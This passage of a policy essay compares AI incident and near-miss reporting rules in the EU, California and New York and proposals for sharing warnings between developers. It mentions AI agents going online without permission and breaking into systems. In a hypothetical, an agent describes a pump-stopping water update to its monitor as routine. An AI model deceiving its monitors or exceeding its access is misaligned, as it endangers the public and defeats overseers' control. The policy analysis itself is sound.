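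The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), a draft form for high-risk systems, has separate fields for the date of the incident and the date and time of its detection. Neither OECD entry gives a date of detection, and only the second gives even a rough period for the incidents. If reports gave exact dates for both the incident and its detection, an authority could calculate how long incidents go unnoticed at different companies.

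The Act's rule on post-market monitoring comes closest to pattern analysis. It requires providers of high-risk systems to plan how they will collect and analyse information about performance in use. The Omnibus withdrew the Commission's power to impose a standard template for these plans. The Commission must instead publish guidance, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. A company could include near-misses in its plan, but Article 73 would not oblige it to report them.

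#### General-purpose models in the EU

The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company must report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of becoming aware of it, even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies have ten days to report deaths and fifteen to report other serious harms.

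The first report can be brief because more must follow. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement, the root cause and any corrective action, which is much closer to what an engineer needs than the OECD entry. The code also requires companies to include patterns from their monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near-misses. The AI Office can therefore receive near-miss data, but only after a serious incident.

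The code also requires companies to look for incidents in news reports, research papers and public databases, and to let users and outside developers report them. These measures might help a company learn of harm to a customer, but they would not have uncovered Anthropic's April break-in, because the affected organisation had not noticed it.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

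- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Deception must be reported even if it does no harm, unless it happens during a test designed to provoke it. This is the only real way the incident rules cover near-misses. Large developers must also regularly send summaries to the state of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and could choose to mention near-misses there.

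The public can report incidents too. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the state must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. Outside engineers will therefore learn roughly what kinds of incident occurred and probably not how to prevent them.

New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The main difference for an incident team is that New York will give it three days to report an event, compared with 15 in California, so the team may have to report before it understands the cause.

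### One near-miss under each definition

In a hypothetical near-miss, a frontier developer sells a city an agent that maintains the control software for its water supply. The agent runs on the developer's newest model. It prepares an update that would stop the pumps for several days and describes it to the developer's monitor as routine. An engineer who happens to be working late opens the file and cancels the update.

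Article 73 would not require a report, even after December 2027, because the pumps never stopped. Neither would Article 55 or the code. If the engineer had gone home on time and the city had suffered a serious and irreversible disruption, the AI Office would have been due a report of the same fault within two days.

In California, the developer would have to decide whether the agent's description was deception or an honest mistake. If it was deception, the developer would also have to judge whether it showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, and a few days without water might not count as one. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether to report the event. New York's law would raise much the same questions. Only the developer can read the transcripts that contain the evidence, and a first reading can be unreliable, as Anthropic found when it changed its mind about its July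 incidents.

Another problem is that the deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident. For Anthropic's April break-in, no deadline could have started until staff found it in July. A company that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report, misses no deadline and avoids the legal work that thorough searching brings. Regulators could reduce this advantage by also asking companies what share of their activity they examine.

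The amended AI Act excludes models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI might argue that the exclusion covers it. That argument would be much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part.

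### Proposals for a better system

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries and found that few serve both learning and accountability. People who fear a fine are less willing to describe their mistakes. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that AI may need several systems. For example, a regulator could receive mandatory reports of serious harm, while a body without the power to punish collects near-misses, as NASA does for aviation.

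Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting works for serious harm. One analysis that Wei and Heim cite estimates that 90% of the reports in MedWatch, a US government database of problems with drugs and medical devices, come from manufacturers, who must report by law. Another found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% after US states required companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general.

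The second analysis also shows how much a law's wording matters. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies did not report these thefts even when the encryption key was stolen too. In states that closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI law that covers only completed harm deliberately leaves a much larger gap.

Voluntary systems can fail for lack of members. US railways copied the aviation system and also had NASA run theirs, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily. They compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run the aviation system, but staff at AI developers have almost no unions. AI failures also affect many industries, so many more organisations would have to take part.

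In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Developers would have to report certain severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and anyone could voluntarily report less serious ones. They want the mandatory list to start narrow, so that low-priority reports don't overwhelm the agency, and to change after regular reviews. Near-misses would probably be reported voluntarily at first, though the agency could add a type of near-miss to the mandatory list once it had seen enough cases.

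They would also send reports through existing agencies where possible. A failure in a medical device would go to the US Food and Drug Administration, and one in aviation to NASA's reporting system. People who already know the industry would then handle each report, but this could hide a fault in a general-purpose model. Suppose a model confuses two units of measurement, and the error nearly causes an overdose in a hospital, a fuelling mistake at an airport and a wrong payment at a bank. Three agencies would each receive a single report, and someone would need to search all three agencies' records by model version to find the common cause.

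Gailmard and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest cross-references between agencies, possibly through a central AI office. Without such coordination in US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have ended up with at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another.

All of these designs need people to read the reports. Gailmard and colleagues note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon alone invested $4 billion in Anthropic. The EU's Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but sets no figure. An office that received thousands of reports but had too few investigators would repeat the mistake that Macrae criticised in hospitals.

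### The arguments over sharing

The strongest reason to share near-misses is that companies make similar mistakes. Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. If OpenAI had warned other developers in late May, when its staff first saw agents online without permission, Anthropic could have started looking about eight weeks earlier.

Companies have reason to hesitate before reporting incidents because a report might become evidence in a lawsuit. A firm that fears this may also keep fewer records, leaving its own analysts with less to study. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians were more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious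 incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This offers some reassurance, but less than a promise that nobody can use the report in court.

Legal protection could also make it harder for injured people to prove what a company knew, if it kept reports of actual harm secret. Manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. Protection is much easier to justify for near-misses, which have no victims to compensate.

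A shared transcript may also reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models, or show an attacker a weakness that still works. Wei and Heim note that a fault in a model's behaviour may be harder to remove than a security flaw, which developers can often patch, so a published description could remain dangerous for longer. Competitors who exchange information may worry about antitrust law.

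These objections apply mainly to detailed records. A useful warning can be short, as in this invented example: "In a test built by a contractor, the model's instructions ruled out internet access, but the connection was open. Check the connection itself before each run." It describes Anthropic's mistake without revealing a training method or a way to attack anyone. Engineers fixing a fault in the model itself would need more detail, which a trusted body could hold under stricter rules.

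### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the most obvious channel for such warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. A near-miss could fall under any of these categories, but the agreement has no separate category for near-misses.

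Little is publicly known about how members use the agreement. There is no public yearly count of warnings sent and changes made in response, so outsiders can't tell whether the agreement works better than the railways' scheme did.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended another channel, a centre for sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Gailmard and colleagues call the plan a positive first step but not a full reporting system. A centre devoted to security threats might not cover accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder.

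Anthropic's search in July is still the clearest known case of one AI company learning from another's failure, and it followed a public disclosure. A private agreement might not have brought the warning much sooner, because the early signs had not reached even the people leading OpenAI's response.
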